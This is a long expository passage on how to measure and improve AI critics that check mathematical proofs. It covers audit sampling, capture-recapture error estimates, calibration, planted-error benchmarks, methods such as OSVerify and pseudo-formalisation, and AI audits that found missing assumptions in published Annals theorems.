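*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of them have the disease. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of them have the disease. If researchers count only the patients with biopsies, the scan appears to catch 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But two thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans have the disease, which suggests about 67 cases among all 100. One in eight of those with normal scans has it, which suggests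 50 cases among all 400. The scan therefore catches about 67 of 117 cases, or 57%.

Testers of critics can make the same correction by auditing a random sample of the unflagged proofs. A 10% audit of the 920 means reading 92, and about 4 of them should be flawed. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 40 misses, which recovers the true catch rate of 60%. The sample has to be random because a tester who picked the most suspicious-looking proofs would find more flaws, and multiplying by ten would then overestimate the misses.

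The estimate is rough because the audit could easily have found 2 or 6 flawed proofs by chance, which would make the estimated catch rate 75% or 50%, respectively. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in their example. When they reduced the number of diseased patients among the 40 biopsied after a normal scan from five to none, the corrected rate rose from 57% to 100%.

An audit that finds no flaws may still have missed some, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari use a standard bound on how many could remain. If n randomly chosen proofs contain no flaws, then with 95% confidence the share of flawed proofs in the pile is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For n = 92 this is 3.2%, so up to 29 of the 920 proofs could still be flawed. To rule out ten or more at the same confidence, testers would have to read about 240 proofs and find no flaws.

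Lawyers who search large document collections for evidence have long run such audits. They call the share of relevant documents left in the unreviewed pile "elusion". A sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate it to within two percentage points, according to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021). But according to *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), samples of this size still give only a coarse estimate of how much of the relevant material a search found. In the example, about 4.3% of the proofs the critic passed were flawed. An error of two points either way would put the number of misses anywhere from 21 to 58, and the catch rate anywhere from 74% down to 51%.

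Auditing mathematics is difficult because the auditor has to establish that a proof is sound, which is the hardest label to obtain. With a small random sample, experts can concentrate on a few proofs and follow them until the labels arrive. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, auditing becomes less worthwhile as the share of sound work rises, because the auditor still has to spend the effort and risk false alarms but finds fewer errors. So people are most likely to stop auditing once the work looks good.

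### Estimating the errors nobody found

Comparing two critics gives an estimate of how many errors were missed with less labeling, since only the errors they report need labels. Suppose two critics read the same long manuscript, and one finds 20 real errors, the other finds 15, and 10 errors appear on both lists. The second critic found 10 of the first critic's 20, so it seems to find about half of the errors. If its 15 errors are half of the total, the manuscript contains about 30. Together the critics found 25 different errors, which leaves about 5 unfound.

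George Pólya proposed this method for proofreaders in 1975, and Klazar (2025) explains the reasoning in *Cardinalities in proofreading*. If there are e errors and the two readers find each one with probabilities p and q, the first finds about pe errors and the second about qe. If they work independently, they both find about pqe of the same errors. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives e, so the estimate is ab/c, where a and b are the readers' counts and c is the number of errors both found.

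False alarms must be removed from the lists first, because they inflate a and b. With 30 errors and critics as good as these, chance typically moves the estimate by about four either way, nearly as much as the five errors it is supposed to reveal. Klazar proves that the formula becomes reliable as the number of errors grows, but his proof guarantees nothing for a text with only 30.

The formula divides by zero when the overlap is zero. A corrected version, (a + 1)(b + 1)/(c + 1) − 1, avoids this and gives 29.5 in the example above, but it can still mislead. *Context Engineering* (2026) applies it to a case in which one reviewer found nothing and the other found 12 defects. The estimate is 12, which would mean that no undiscovered defects remain, but a reviewer who found nothing provides no evidence for that.

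The formula's most serious weakness is its assumption that the critics find errors independently. Suppose a manuscript has 100 errors, 50 easy and 50 hard, and each of two critics finds an easy error 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. Each critic finds 50 errors. They share about 41, nearly all of them easy, so the formula gives 50 × 50 / 41 = 61. The critics have found 59 different errors between them, so the formula implies that two remain, when in fact 41 do.

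Neither critic in this example influences the other, but the estimate still fails because both find the same errors hard to spot. Software engineers have developed versions of the method that allow for some bugs being harder to find than others, and *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) tries several of them. These versions can help with hard errors, but only if someone finds a few of those errors.

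Critics can all miss the same error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran eleven AI reviewers on them. Together the reviewers caught 93. Litvak had created each of the other seven by deleting information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. Comparing the reviewers' lists could not have revealed these seven, because they weren't on any list. AI systems also tend to fail together. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were all wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The overlap estimate is therefore best read as a minimum. A random audit avoids this problem if the auditor can find the errors that the critics miss.

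### Small samples

Nie and colleagues' research-level set has only 35 sound proofs, too few to measure a false-rejection rate precisely. If a critic's true rate is q, the chance that it rejects none of n sound proofs is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% with n = 35 gives an upper bound on q of 8.2%, so a critic that accepts all 35 could still reject about one sound proof in twelve. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% would require the critic to accept all of at least 59 sound proofs.

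With 35 sound proofs, a 5% limit on false rejections allows only one. Allowing one instead of none raised the catch rate of Nie and colleagues' critic from 50.4% to 58%. A critic that rejects one of 35 sound proofs may reject as many as 13% of sound proofs overall.

The 58% has a reported standard deviation of 3.1 points, which measures how far the result moves when the critic's votes are redrawn on the same 94 proofs. It does not include the variation from the choice of proofs. With 59 flawed proofs, that variation adds a margin of about 13 points either way, and the reading load of 9.4 could be anywhere between 7 and 12. The comparison between the two critics is more certain than these margins suggest, because both read the same proofs.

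The 94 proofs also answer only 20 problems, and attempts at the same problem probably share its difficulties, so the true margin is likely even wider. One remedy is to treat each problem or paper as a single unit. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) computes its margins this way, repeatedly drawing whole papers at random, with all their errors, and recalculating the score each time.

Rankings need the same caution. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human graders judged proofs with 90.4% accuracy (± 2.6 points) and GPT-5 with 89.3% (± 3.5 points), a difference too small to show which was better.

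### Scoring stated confidence

A critic can also estimate how likely a proof is to be sound. These estimates are useful to a judge only if they are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the proofs given an 80% chance of being sound turn out to be sound. To check calibration, a reliability diagram plots the critic's stated confidence against the share of proofs that turned out to be sound.

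A critic can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone choose which proofs to read. Suppose 5 of 100 proofs are sound. A critic that gives every proof a 5% chance of being sound is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish between them. Another critic gives 10 of the proofs, including all five sound ones, a 50% chance and the other 90 a 0% chance. It is also perfectly calibrated, and it narrows the search to 10 proofs.

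The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging forecasts, separates the two critics. For each proof, testers take the critic's stated probability that the proof is sound, subtract 1 if it was sound and 0 if it was flawed, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. The first critic scores (5 × 0.95² + 95 × 0.05²)/100 = 0.0475, and the second scores (10 × 0.5²)/100 = 0.025. Both scores are small because sound proofs are rare, so testers should compare a critic's score with the score of a critic who always states the base rate.

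*TCSAlgBench* (2026) gives an example of this problem. It tests AI models on 398 research-level challenges in theoretical computer science and records how confident each model is in its own proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 had the smallest gaps between confidence and results, around 2 points, compared with about 4 to 12 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the checking procedure accepted only about 2% of Opus's proofs, compared with 12% to 18% of Sol's. A model that always reported very low confidence would have the same small gap, so the paper warns that the figures do not show that Opus can recognise its rare successes.

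### Planted and natural errors

Planting errors makes it possible to score a critic without waiting for the truth, but the catch rate then depends on which errors the person planting them chooses. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, almost every system caught more errors as they went from subtle to blatant. The type of error mattered as much. With one set of instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 22% of one type and 80% of another.

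Litvak's first set of errors was so basic that the AI models caught nearly all of them. He made the test harder over several rounds, largely by deleting text, until the best system caught 71 of 100. If he had stopped earlier, he would have published a much higher score for the same system. He did not check the systems' other comments. GPT-5.5 made 704 comments in one run and caught 66 planted errors. Some of the remaining comments may have been right, because the original papers had faults of their own, but nobody knows how many.

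Some methods of planting errors make them easier to find. *FLAWS* (2025) has AI models write the errors and instructs them to make each one detectable from the paper's text alone. This is fair to the critic, but it excludes mistakes that only someone who knows the literature would notice.

Every review system tested in *Beyond Imitation* (2026) did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that an AI model had inserted. Planted errors like these are still useful for comparing two versions of a critic, but a critic's catch rate on them is probably higher than its catch rate on real mistakes.

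Litvak considers reweighting the results to match natural errors. If critics catch only 10% of some type of error, testers could count each one they find in real papers as ten. As he says, this fails for a type that no system can catch, because zero multiplied by any weight is still zero.

### Leaked items, wrong labels and tuned thresholds

A critic may know the answer to a test item from its training. Litvak published his papers and errors in full, accepting that they could then no longer be used as a test. Nie and colleagues guarded against this problem in two of their three sets, whose problems appeared after the tested models were released. In the third set, the sound proofs are official solutions to the Putnam competition, which have long been public, and AI models wrote the flawed ones. A critic could score well on this set without finding any errors, by remembering the official solutions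 or noticing which proofs an AI had written.

Nie and colleagues also had to correct wrong labels. When they re-examined one set, they found flaws in five of the 42 solutions that experts had marked as sound. One of the five was about a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The solution claimed that every cut must run all the way across the large rectangle. This is false for a square with one rectangle filling its top half and two squares side by side below, because the vertical cut stops halfway. A perfect critic would have rejected all five solutions, which would have given it a false-rejection rate of 12% under the original labels.

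Testers can also make a critic look better than it is through their choice of threshold. If a critic gives 16 verdicts on each proof, somebody has to decide how many rejections it takes to fail the proof. In their main results, Nie and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest catch rate on the test proofs themselves. Users can't do this because they have to set the threshold before they know the answers. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees require that the labels used to certify a filter were not also used to design it.

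Nie and colleagues tested the stricter rule by setting each critic's threshold at the second-highest score it gave to any of 100 sound Putnam solutions that were not in the test. A critic could then reject only proofs that scored higher. The panel of voters had a threshold of 16 out of 16, because at least two sound solutions had drawn unanimous rejections. No proof can score higher than 16, so the panel caught none of the 58 flawed proofs, compared with 38% when the threshold was chosen on the test set. The critic that checks each proposed error still caught 45 of the 58 and rejected 2 of 50 sound proofs.

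This rule needs at least 45 sound proofs from outside the test to give 90% confidence that the false-rejection rate is below 5%. With only 35, even the highest score among them would be too low a threshold, because there is a 17% chance (0.95³⁵) that all 35 come from the 95% of sound proofs with the lowest scores, and the rule allows only 10%.

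## How do AI critics search a proof, and how much do they find?

A well-chosen threshold makes the best use of a critic's scores, but the quality of those scores depends on how the critic searches. This is why, in tests by Nie and colleagues, the same language model caught far more flawed research-level proofs when it proposed errors and checked each one than when it acted as a panel of voters. Researchers have developed several search methods, most of them to fix a weakness in a simpler one.

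### One reading of the whole proof

The simplest critic is a language model that reads the problem and the whole solution, then gives a verdict. How many errors it catches depends heavily on its instructions as well as on the model. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, gave the open model Qwen3-30B three sets of instructions for judging 204 competition proofs and took the majority of five verdicts on each proof. With general-purpose instructions, the model accepted 99.9% of the sound proofs, but only 18% of all the proofs it accepted were sound. With instructions taken from a system for solving olympiad problems, it accepted 87% of the sound proofs, and 58% of all the proofs it accepted were sound.

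Mahdavi and colleagues then trained the model on proofs that people had labelled, rewarding each verdict that matched the label. After training, the choice of instructions mattered much less. They also tested the trained model on problems with a numerical answer, where a wrong answer exposes a wrong solution. Among the solutions it accepted, the share with the right answer rose only from about 60% to 63%, which is within the noise. They suspect the model had mostly learned to recognise badly presented arguments, such as those with missing justifications, and had not become better at following the mathematics.

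### Many readings and a vote

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may reach a different verdict when it reads the same proof again. Testers can have it read the proof many times and count the rejections. Suppose each reading has a 30% chance of catching a certain subtle error and a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a certain sound proof. If the readings are independent, the number of rejections required to fail a proof greatly affects how often the error is caught and how often the sound proof is failed.

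| Rule for rejecting | Flawed proof rejected | Sound proof rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reading objects | 30% | 5% |
| At least 3 of 5 object | 16% | 0.1% |
| At least 1 of 5 objects | 83% | 23% |
| At least 3 of 16 object | 90% | 4% |

Majority voting makes this critic worse at catching the error, because most of its readings miss it. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that majority voting made almost no difference on olympiad solutions, however many readings they added.

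A panel of voters with an adjustable threshold is meant to find rules like the promising one in the last row, but in practice the gain from more readings levels off early. When Nie and colleagues increased the number of readings from 16 to 64, the catch rate at a 5% limit on false rejections fell from 41.4% to 39.7% on competition problems and stayed at 35.6% on research-level ones.

The table assumes that the model objects to all flawed proofs at one rate and to all sound proofs at another, but real proofs vary. A flawed proof may contain an error that the model notices in only 10% of readings, while a sound proof with an unusual step draws objections in 30%. Extra readings estimate these rates more precisely, but any threshold that rejects the first proof also rejects the second. Mixing different critics might help if they made mistakes on different proofs. But when Mahdavi and colleagues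 used such mixtures to pick the best of several proofs, the mixtures generally did no better than the best single critic.

### Rejecting on a single objection

Huang and colleagues argue that finding an error is the hard part, and that a capable model usually has good reasons when it objects. Their critic therefore rejects a proof as soon as it finds an error in any reading.

They also changed what each reading covers. In their most efficient version, the model first reads the whole proof. If it finds no error, it reads the proof again in two halves, concentrating on one at a time, and then, if it still finds none, in quarters. This takes at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 readings, and a proof with an obvious error needs only one. A minimum length stops the pieces from becoming too small to make sense.

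They tested this on 1,000 olympiad-level solutions that people had graded out of 7, counting a solution as sound only if it earned all 7 points. With this method, GPT-5-mini caught 81.6% of the flawed solutions, up from about 66% with a single reading, but it also wrongly rejected 15% of the sound ones, up from 8.3%.

Huang and colleagues then read a sample of the false rejections and sorted them by whether the critic's objection was right.

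| Critic | Serious error that the graders missed | Minor slip | Baseless objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

If the GPT-5-mini sample is typical, about half of its 15% false rejections caught real errors. The researchers sorted the cases themselves while looking at the critic's objections, so an independent grader might have classified some differently. The result in the last row is less open to dispute. For a weak model, nearly every extra objection is a mistake, and a rule that acts on every objection does the most harm.

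Even with a stronger model, the rule rejects more sound proofs in some sets than in others. Nie and colleagues applied it to 16 whole-proof readings by GPT-5-mini. On one set of competition solutions, the model rejected none of the 37 sound proofs and caught 82.9% of the flawed ones. On two other sets, one of them research-level, it rejected more than 10% of the sound proofs, which exceeded every limit they had set.

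### OSVerify: propose errors, then check each one

Nie and colleagues' method, OSVerify, also searches widely for errors, but it checks each suspected error before rejecting a proof. It rests on the guess that for models, as Leike argued for human judges, checking a reported error is easier than finding one.

They tested this guess by measuring how well the open model gpt-oss-120b separated flawed proofs from sound ones, and real, serious errors from other proposed errors. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.68 on whole proofs and 0.90 on proposed errors. The comparison favours the method somewhat, because people labelled the proofs while another AI model, GPT-6 Astra, labelled the proposed errors. Two AI models may agree with each other more readily than either agrees with people.

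OSVerify first has the model split the proof into two consecutive parts at a sensible boundary, then split each part again. It stops after two rounds, or earlier if a part is too small to divide. This produces up to seven overlapping texts: the whole proof, two halves and four quarters.

A component called the proposer then looks for errors in each of the seven. It always receives the problem, the complete proof and the part it should concentrate on. For each suspected error, it has to quote the passage and explain why the step fails and how the failure undermines the conclusion. It is instructed to ignore typos and routine algebra that a competent reader could fill in. When it looks at the whole proof, it also checks whether the argument answers the question, for example whether a proof that should cover all cases covers only some. The program merges identical proposals from different levels.

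Next, a validator receives the problem, the full proof and one proposed error at a time. It labels each proposal "not real", "minor" or "substantial". Take the solution that replaces cos 568° with cos 208°, applies the false rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and ends at n = 28. Suppose the proposer returns these three objections:

- The rule lacks a minus sign. The validator should call this substantial, since the answer depends on it.
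- The solution doesn't explain why it may subtract 360°. This is true but minor, because any reader can supply the reason.
- 568 − 360 is 198. This is not real, because the subtraction in the solution is right.

The validator judges each proposal 16 times, and the proposal's score is the share of "substantial" verdicts. The proof's score is the highest score among its proposals, and OSVerify rejects the proof if that score reaches the threshold. Using the maximum makes sense because one fatal error invalidates a proof, and averaging would let two baseless objections dilute a correct one.

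The maximum rule also makes the method depend heavily on the validator. If the validator wrongly confirmed 1% of baseless objections, a sound proof with ten of them would have about a 10% chance of being rejected, and one with thirty about 26%. The proposer made only 672 proposals for one set of 200 short competition proofs, or about three each, but it could make many more for long research papers.

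### Training the validator

Nie and colleagues also trained the validator on 1,687 proposed errors. They labelled every error proposed in a sound proof as a false alarm. Errors proposed in a flawed proof were not necessarily real, so they gave an untrained validator the reference solution and, where one existed, the grading guide, and asked it for five verdicts on each proposal. They kept a proposal as a true error only if the validator judged it substantial at least three times, and discarded the rest.

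During training the validator no longer saw the reference solution. It made eight attempts at each item and earned a reward for each correct verdict. Validators trained without the screening step caught 4.8 points less on one test set and 2.3 and 0.6 points less on the other two.

### What OSVerify caught

Nie and colleagues used three test sets, and the differences between them affect how far the results can be trusted. Hard2Verify contains 200 AI-written solutions to recent competition problems. Experts marked each of the 1,860 steps in these solutions as right or wrong, and a solution counts as sound only if every step is right. Putnam100 contains 108 solutions to problems from the Putnam competition. FirstProof-Eval contains 94 solutions to the 20 research problems from First Proof's two rounds. People wrote 17 of these solutions, and AI systems wrote the rest.

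The table gives the catch rate, in per cent, that each method reached while rejecting no more than 5% of the sound proofs.

| Test set | Flawed | Sound | Voting, gpt-oss-120b | OSVerify, gpt-oss-120b | With trained validator | Voting, GPT-5-mini | OSVerify, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 58 | 50 | 38.4 | 70.4 | 89.6 | 58.1 | 82.9 |
| Hard2Verify | 163 | 37 | 69.2 | 84.7 | 83.2 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
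| FirstProof-Eval | 59 | 35 | 35.9 | 58.0 | 62.3 | 42.6 | 60.0 |

OSVerify beat voting in all six comparisons, though with GPT-5-mini on Hard2Verify the gain was under three points. It also uses a lot of computation, reading and writing roughly 187,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per solution on Hard2Verify, about half of them for the validator. The extra computation doesn't explain the whole gain. With about 128,000 tokens per Putnam solution, voting caught 41.4% and OSVerify 86.2%, although the researchers used the test proofs themselves to pick OSVerify's best settings for that number of tokens.

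Training the validator helped most on Putnam100. The 4.3-point gain on FirstProof-Eval amounts to two or three of the 59 flawed proofs. The score fell slightly on Hard2Verify, and Nie and colleagues explain that the untrained validator was already confirming nearly every real error the proposer found. Further improvement would require the proposer to find more errors.

These results have two weaknesses. The researchers tuned each threshold on the test proofs. Their one check with a threshold fixed beforehand used Putnam100, where a critic could tell the official solutions from the flawed, AI-written ones partly by their style.

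Superficial features can be a strong clue to whether a proof is correct. Mahdavi and colleagues tested a deliberately crude rule on a set of AI-written proofs. It rejected every solution to a problem that contained the word "triangle" and accepted other solutions only if they contained three hyphens in a row. It was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. The rule worked because models often get geometry wrong, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the sound proofs, often separate sections with hyphens. A small classifier that could not follow an argument was right 75% of the time.

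A program trained for the task can tell human proofs from AI proofs even more easily. The detector in *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) recognised 92% of proofs by leading AI models and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of human-written passages.

Nobody has shown that OSVerify uses such clues. The voters saw the same proofs, clues included, and caught only 38.4%, which suggests that the clues alone don't make the task easy. The trained validator is more open to doubt, because 1,044 of its 1,687 training items came from the researchers' own Putnam collection. It may have learned to dismiss objections to anything that reads like an official solution, or it may have become better at Putnam problems, and the scores don't show which explanation is right. Hard2Verify largely avoids this problem because AI models wrote both its sound and its flawed solutions, and OSVerify's lead over voting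 is smaller there.

### Rewriting the proof before checking it

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) take a different approach, borrowed from proof assistants. A formal proof is easy to check partly because it consists of small pieces, each with its assumptions and conclusion stated. Their method uses a language model to rewrite an ordinary proof in that form, still in ordinary mathematical language.

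Each piece, or block, has a list of premises, a conclusion and an argument from the premises to the conclusion. The rewritten proof also records which blocks rely on which others. These links must not form a loop, because the proof would then assume what it is meant to prove.

A critic then checks the blocks one at a time, judging whether each block's conclusion follows. It sees the block's premises and argument and the statements of any other blocks that the block relies on, which it takes as proved. Another model collects the objections, discards the trivial ones according to how strict the user wants to be, and gives the verdict. The procedure runs several times, and the proof is rejected if any run rejects it.

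Their example is a flawed solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. An early step shows that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma treats this as meaning that all non-zero members of S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since {1, −2} meets the first condition but has members of both signs. The two steps are far apart in the original solution, and both sound reasonable. The rewritten version puts the earlier statement next to the argument that misuses it, and the critic caught the mismatch.

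Unlike a kernel, the critic gives no guarantee. The model that rewrites the proof might also quietly repair a flawed argument or damage a sound one. Barkallah and colleagues reduce this risk by having a model compare the original and rewritten versions and patch the differences, but that model can also be wrong.

The evidence on checking proofs step by step is mixed. Mahdavi and colleagues found that it did not improve their critic. When Barkallah and colleagues dropped the rewriting and checked each original step separately, they got worse results than with the full method, whether or not the critic could see the rest of the solution. Nie and colleagues warn that a critic may object to a step because it cannot see the context, so OSVerify always shows the complete proof.

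On Hard2Verify, the rewriting method found around 90% of the wrong steps using GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs. Simply asking the same model to mark the wrong steps did equally well, but the rewriting method wrongly flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof.

Nie and colleagues combined the two approaches by using the rewriting method as a proposer and passing its objections to their validator. At a 5% limit on false rejections, the combination caught 94.4% of the flawed Hard2Verify solutions, compared with 89.6% for a vote among repeated runs of the rewriting method and 84.7% for OSVerify with its own proposer. The improvement over OSVerify fits their explanation that its proposer had limited its performance on this set.

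### Tests on research papers

Competition solutions are short enough for experts to mark every step. To test critics on research papers, several teams have instead collected errors found after publication. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced an early example, *SPOT*, which contains 83 published scientific papers with 91 errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. No model tested found more than about 21% of the errors.

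Barkallah and colleagues built ArxivMathGradingBench from mathematics preprints posted between 2023 and 2025 and later revised. They searched the revision notes for admissions of a faulty lemma, theorem or proposition, and checked the candidates by hand until they had 100 papers with 109 known errors. A critic reads the PDF and lists where it finds errors, and another model decides whether any of them match the known ones.

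The rewriting method was better here than direct questioning at both finding errors and avoiding false alarms. Even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors. On a subset of 35 papers, the rewriting method kept its advantage with a smaller and a larger model.

The labels in this set give only the location of each error, so a critic that objects to the right lemma for the wrong reason is still counted as catching the error. The labels also cover only errors that authors mentioned, so an objection to a different, real error counts as a false alarm. The reported flag precision is therefore a lower bound.

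FirstProofGradingBench, from the same researchers, fixes both problems but is smaller. Mathematicians had refereed AI-written proofs in the second round of First Proof, and their reports explain what is wrong as well as where. The researchers kept 16 proofs on which the referees agreed. Thirteen are flawed, with 24 errors in total, and three are sound. A critic gets credit only if it gives the right reason.

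With GPT-5.5, one run of the rewriting method found 66% of the errors, and 77% of its objections were right. Direct questioning found 54% of the errors, and 76% of its objections were right. The 12-point difference is about three errors. Dropping the proofs on which referees disagreed probably made the set easier.

### MathErrataBench

The largest of these tests is MathErrataBench. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on the team's own family of open models, describes the benchmark. It contains 200 preprints with 717 known issues, mainly in numerical analysis, the study of how computers approximate mathematical quantities. The team found most of the issues by following up corrections in later versions. Each critic reads a paper's source file once and lists the issues it finds, with their location, type and severity.

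GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of the issues. The next four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and the open model GLM-5.3, each found between 51% and 55%, and Gemini-3.8-Flash came last of the eleven models with 21.6%. Some of the gaps may be due to reasoning effort, which the team set to medium for Sol, Fable and Gemini and to the maximum for the others.

Astra's lead is also partly due to the scoring, which does not penalise extra objections. Astra reported about 15 issues per paper, and the other models reported 2 to 7. Its roughly 3,000 reports matched only 555 known issues. Some of the rest are probably real, since the list of known issues is incomplete, but the benchmark cannot show how many. Someone using Astra to review a paper would have to check all 15 or so reports.

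Every model found a larger share of the 47 serious issues than of the full list. The team calls an issue serious if repairing it would take an essentially new proof or a major weakening of the result, or if no repair is known. Astra found 45 of them and GLM-5.3 found 42.

Those figures are encouraging, but they apply to errors that somebody has already found, mostly the authors. Errors nobody has noticed are missing from the list and are likely to be harder to find. A model may also have seen the corrected version of a paper in training, because the corrections are public. ArxivMathGradingBench has the same two limitations.

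### Which errors critics miss

The K2 Team sorted the 717 issues by kind and worked out how many the average model found.

| Kind of issue | Number | Found | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem claims more than its proof shows | 93 | 55% | The error shrinks like h³ as the step size h shrinks, but the theorem states h⁴ |
| Broken proof step | 210 | 53% | A lemma concludes a stronger kind of convergence than the results it cites provide |
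| Missing or violated premise | 173 | 44% | A proof applies an operator to an input for which it may be undefined |
| Faulty algorithm | 75 | 36% | A simulation lets a quantity go negative that can only be positive or zero |
| Text claims more than the analysis shows | 131 | 35% | The text promises faster convergence than the paper proves |
| Other false statement | 35 | 32% | A formula that holds only in a limit appears as exact |

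The first example matters in practice because halving the step size cuts an error that shrinks like h⁴ to a sixteenth of its size, but one that shrinks like h³ only to an eighth.

Critics do best when a claim and its proof are both in the paper and they only have to compare the two. They do worse with premises, where they have to notice that the paper never checks a condition. Exaggerated claims in the surrounding text are harder still. All eleven models missed 21 of these 131 claims, a higher share than for any other kind of issue, and the only serious issue they all missed was an exaggerated claim. Checking proofs step by step would not help much here, because such claims often lie outside the proofs.

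Models often misdescribe the issues they find. They gave the right severity and type, and named the right result, for only 41% to 56% of those issues, depending on the model. Severity matters to a judge who has to decide whether to reject a paper or ask for a small correction.

Astra found every known issue in 46% of the 200 papers, but described them all correctly in only 12%. Together, the eleven models found 90% of the issues. They missed 72, of which 57 were minor, 14 were moderate and one was serious.

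### From competition problems to research

Critics have lower catch rates on research mathematics than on competition problems. With GPT-5-mini, OSVerify's catch rate was 85.7% on Hard2Verify and 60.0% on FirstProof-Eval, and the drop with gpt-oss-120b was similar. Voting's catch rate fell further, from 82.9% to 42.6% with GPT-5-mini. Barkallah and colleagues found a comparable drop, from about 90% of wrong steps on Hard2Verify to about 60% of known errors in research papers.

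Length is one likely cause, since language models tend to do worse as their input grows and the research-level solutions were much longer than the competition ones. The rewriting method is designed to handle long proofs, and its blocks on Hard2Verify stayed about the same size regardless of proof length. Research proofs also rely on results from other papers, so a critic has to know the conditions under which those results hold. For their hardest test, Barkallah and colleagues told the critic to look up cited definitions on the web and check that each cited result applied.

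Part of the fall in Barkallah and colleagues' figures may be due to something other than difficulty. AI models wrote the Hard2Verify solutions, while people made most of the errors in the research papers, which also have coarser labels. Nie and colleagues' comparison is cleaner, because AI systems wrote most of the proofs in both sets and both count a catch the same way.

Their figures are probably too low for the strongest current models, because they deliberately chose weaker ones so that the problems would be beyond what the critic could reliably solve. People most need a critic in that situation, and it will recur as AI systems produce proofs that are harder for other AI systems to follow. Nobody has yet tested GPT-6 Astra on the same three sets, so we don't know how much of the gap between competition and research remains for the strongest critics.

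## What have AI critics found that people had missed?

MathErrataBench and similar tests score critics on errors that somebody has already reported. Several groups have also run critics on published papers, theorem statements and test problems that people had already approved, then checked at least some of what the critics reported.

An error can survive in approved work because careful readers overlooked it or because nobody read the passage closely. An AI critic that catches what careful readers overlooked can add something to expert review, but if nobody had read the passage closely, a patient person might have found the same error.

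### Errors that careful readers overlooked

The best evidence comes from Browning and colleagues, who stated fifty main theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics* in Lean. Each paper had already passed review at one of the top journals in pure mathematics. The team wrote the formal statements by hand, then reviewed each one in depth for wrong edge cases, missing conditions and departures from the paper.

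The team brought in AI critics only after that. They ran Claude Fable 5 on each file, then GPT-5.6 Sol, then Claude Fable 5 again. They told the models to look for subtle errors in the formal statement and the definitions behind it, and suggested testing special cases. They also invited the models to look for a short proof or disproof of the theorem, because a few lines are unlikely to settle a major result unless it has been stated wrongly. The team checked the findings themselves.

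| Result of the AI audit | Statements |
|---|---|
| No significant issue | 32 |
| An assumption missing from the published paper | 7 |
| A mistake in the team's formal statement | 11 |

The critics found a problem with 18 of the 50 statements that people had already reviewed. Browning and colleagues report one result per statement and do not count the objections they dismissed, so the share of objections that were correct cannot be calculated from the audit.

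The seven missing assumptions made the published theorems false as written. One was missing from Manjul Bhargava's proof of van der Waerden's conjecture, which concerns polynomials of degree n with leading coefficient 1 and other coefficients that are whole numbers between −H and H. The theorem says that at most a fixed multiple of H^(n−1) of them have a Galois group (a group that describes the symmetries among the roots) smaller than the largest possible one. For n = 2, the group is smaller exactly when the quadratic factors as (x − r)(x − s) for whole numbers r and s. The number of such quadratics grows like H log H, because the number of pairs of nonzero whole numbers with a product between −H and H grows at that rate. This eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of H, so the theorem fails for quadratics and needs the condition n ≥ 3.

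Another of the seven papers gives an upper bound with a factor of log ℓ, where ℓ is a whole number that depends on the problem. If ℓ = 1, the logarithm is zero, so the theorem implies that a positive number is at most zero. A third paper, by Gowers, Green, Manners and Tao, omits the condition that a certain set must not be empty.

Browning and colleagues call nearly all of these slips trivial, and none appears to threaten what the authors meant to prove. That is probably why the slips went unnoticed. An expert reading Bhargava's theorem is thinking about higher degrees, has little reason to try n = 2, and supplies the missing condition without noticing its absence.

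The team's own review caught two slips in the published papers. One definition used "least" instead of "greatest", and one theorem omitted the condition that two sets be measurable. The full list has ten slips in nine papers, so people looking for such problems found at most a fifth of them.

The eleven mistakes in the formal statements matter more to anyone who uses the statements as ground truth. If the team had released the set after the human review, more than one statement in five would have been wrong, and a prover could have earned credit for proving a different theorem from the one intended.

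Nobody has reported another misformalisation since the release. The forty accepted Lean proofs rule out mistakes that would make those statements false, but a statement could still be weaker than the published theorem, which would usually make it easier to prove.

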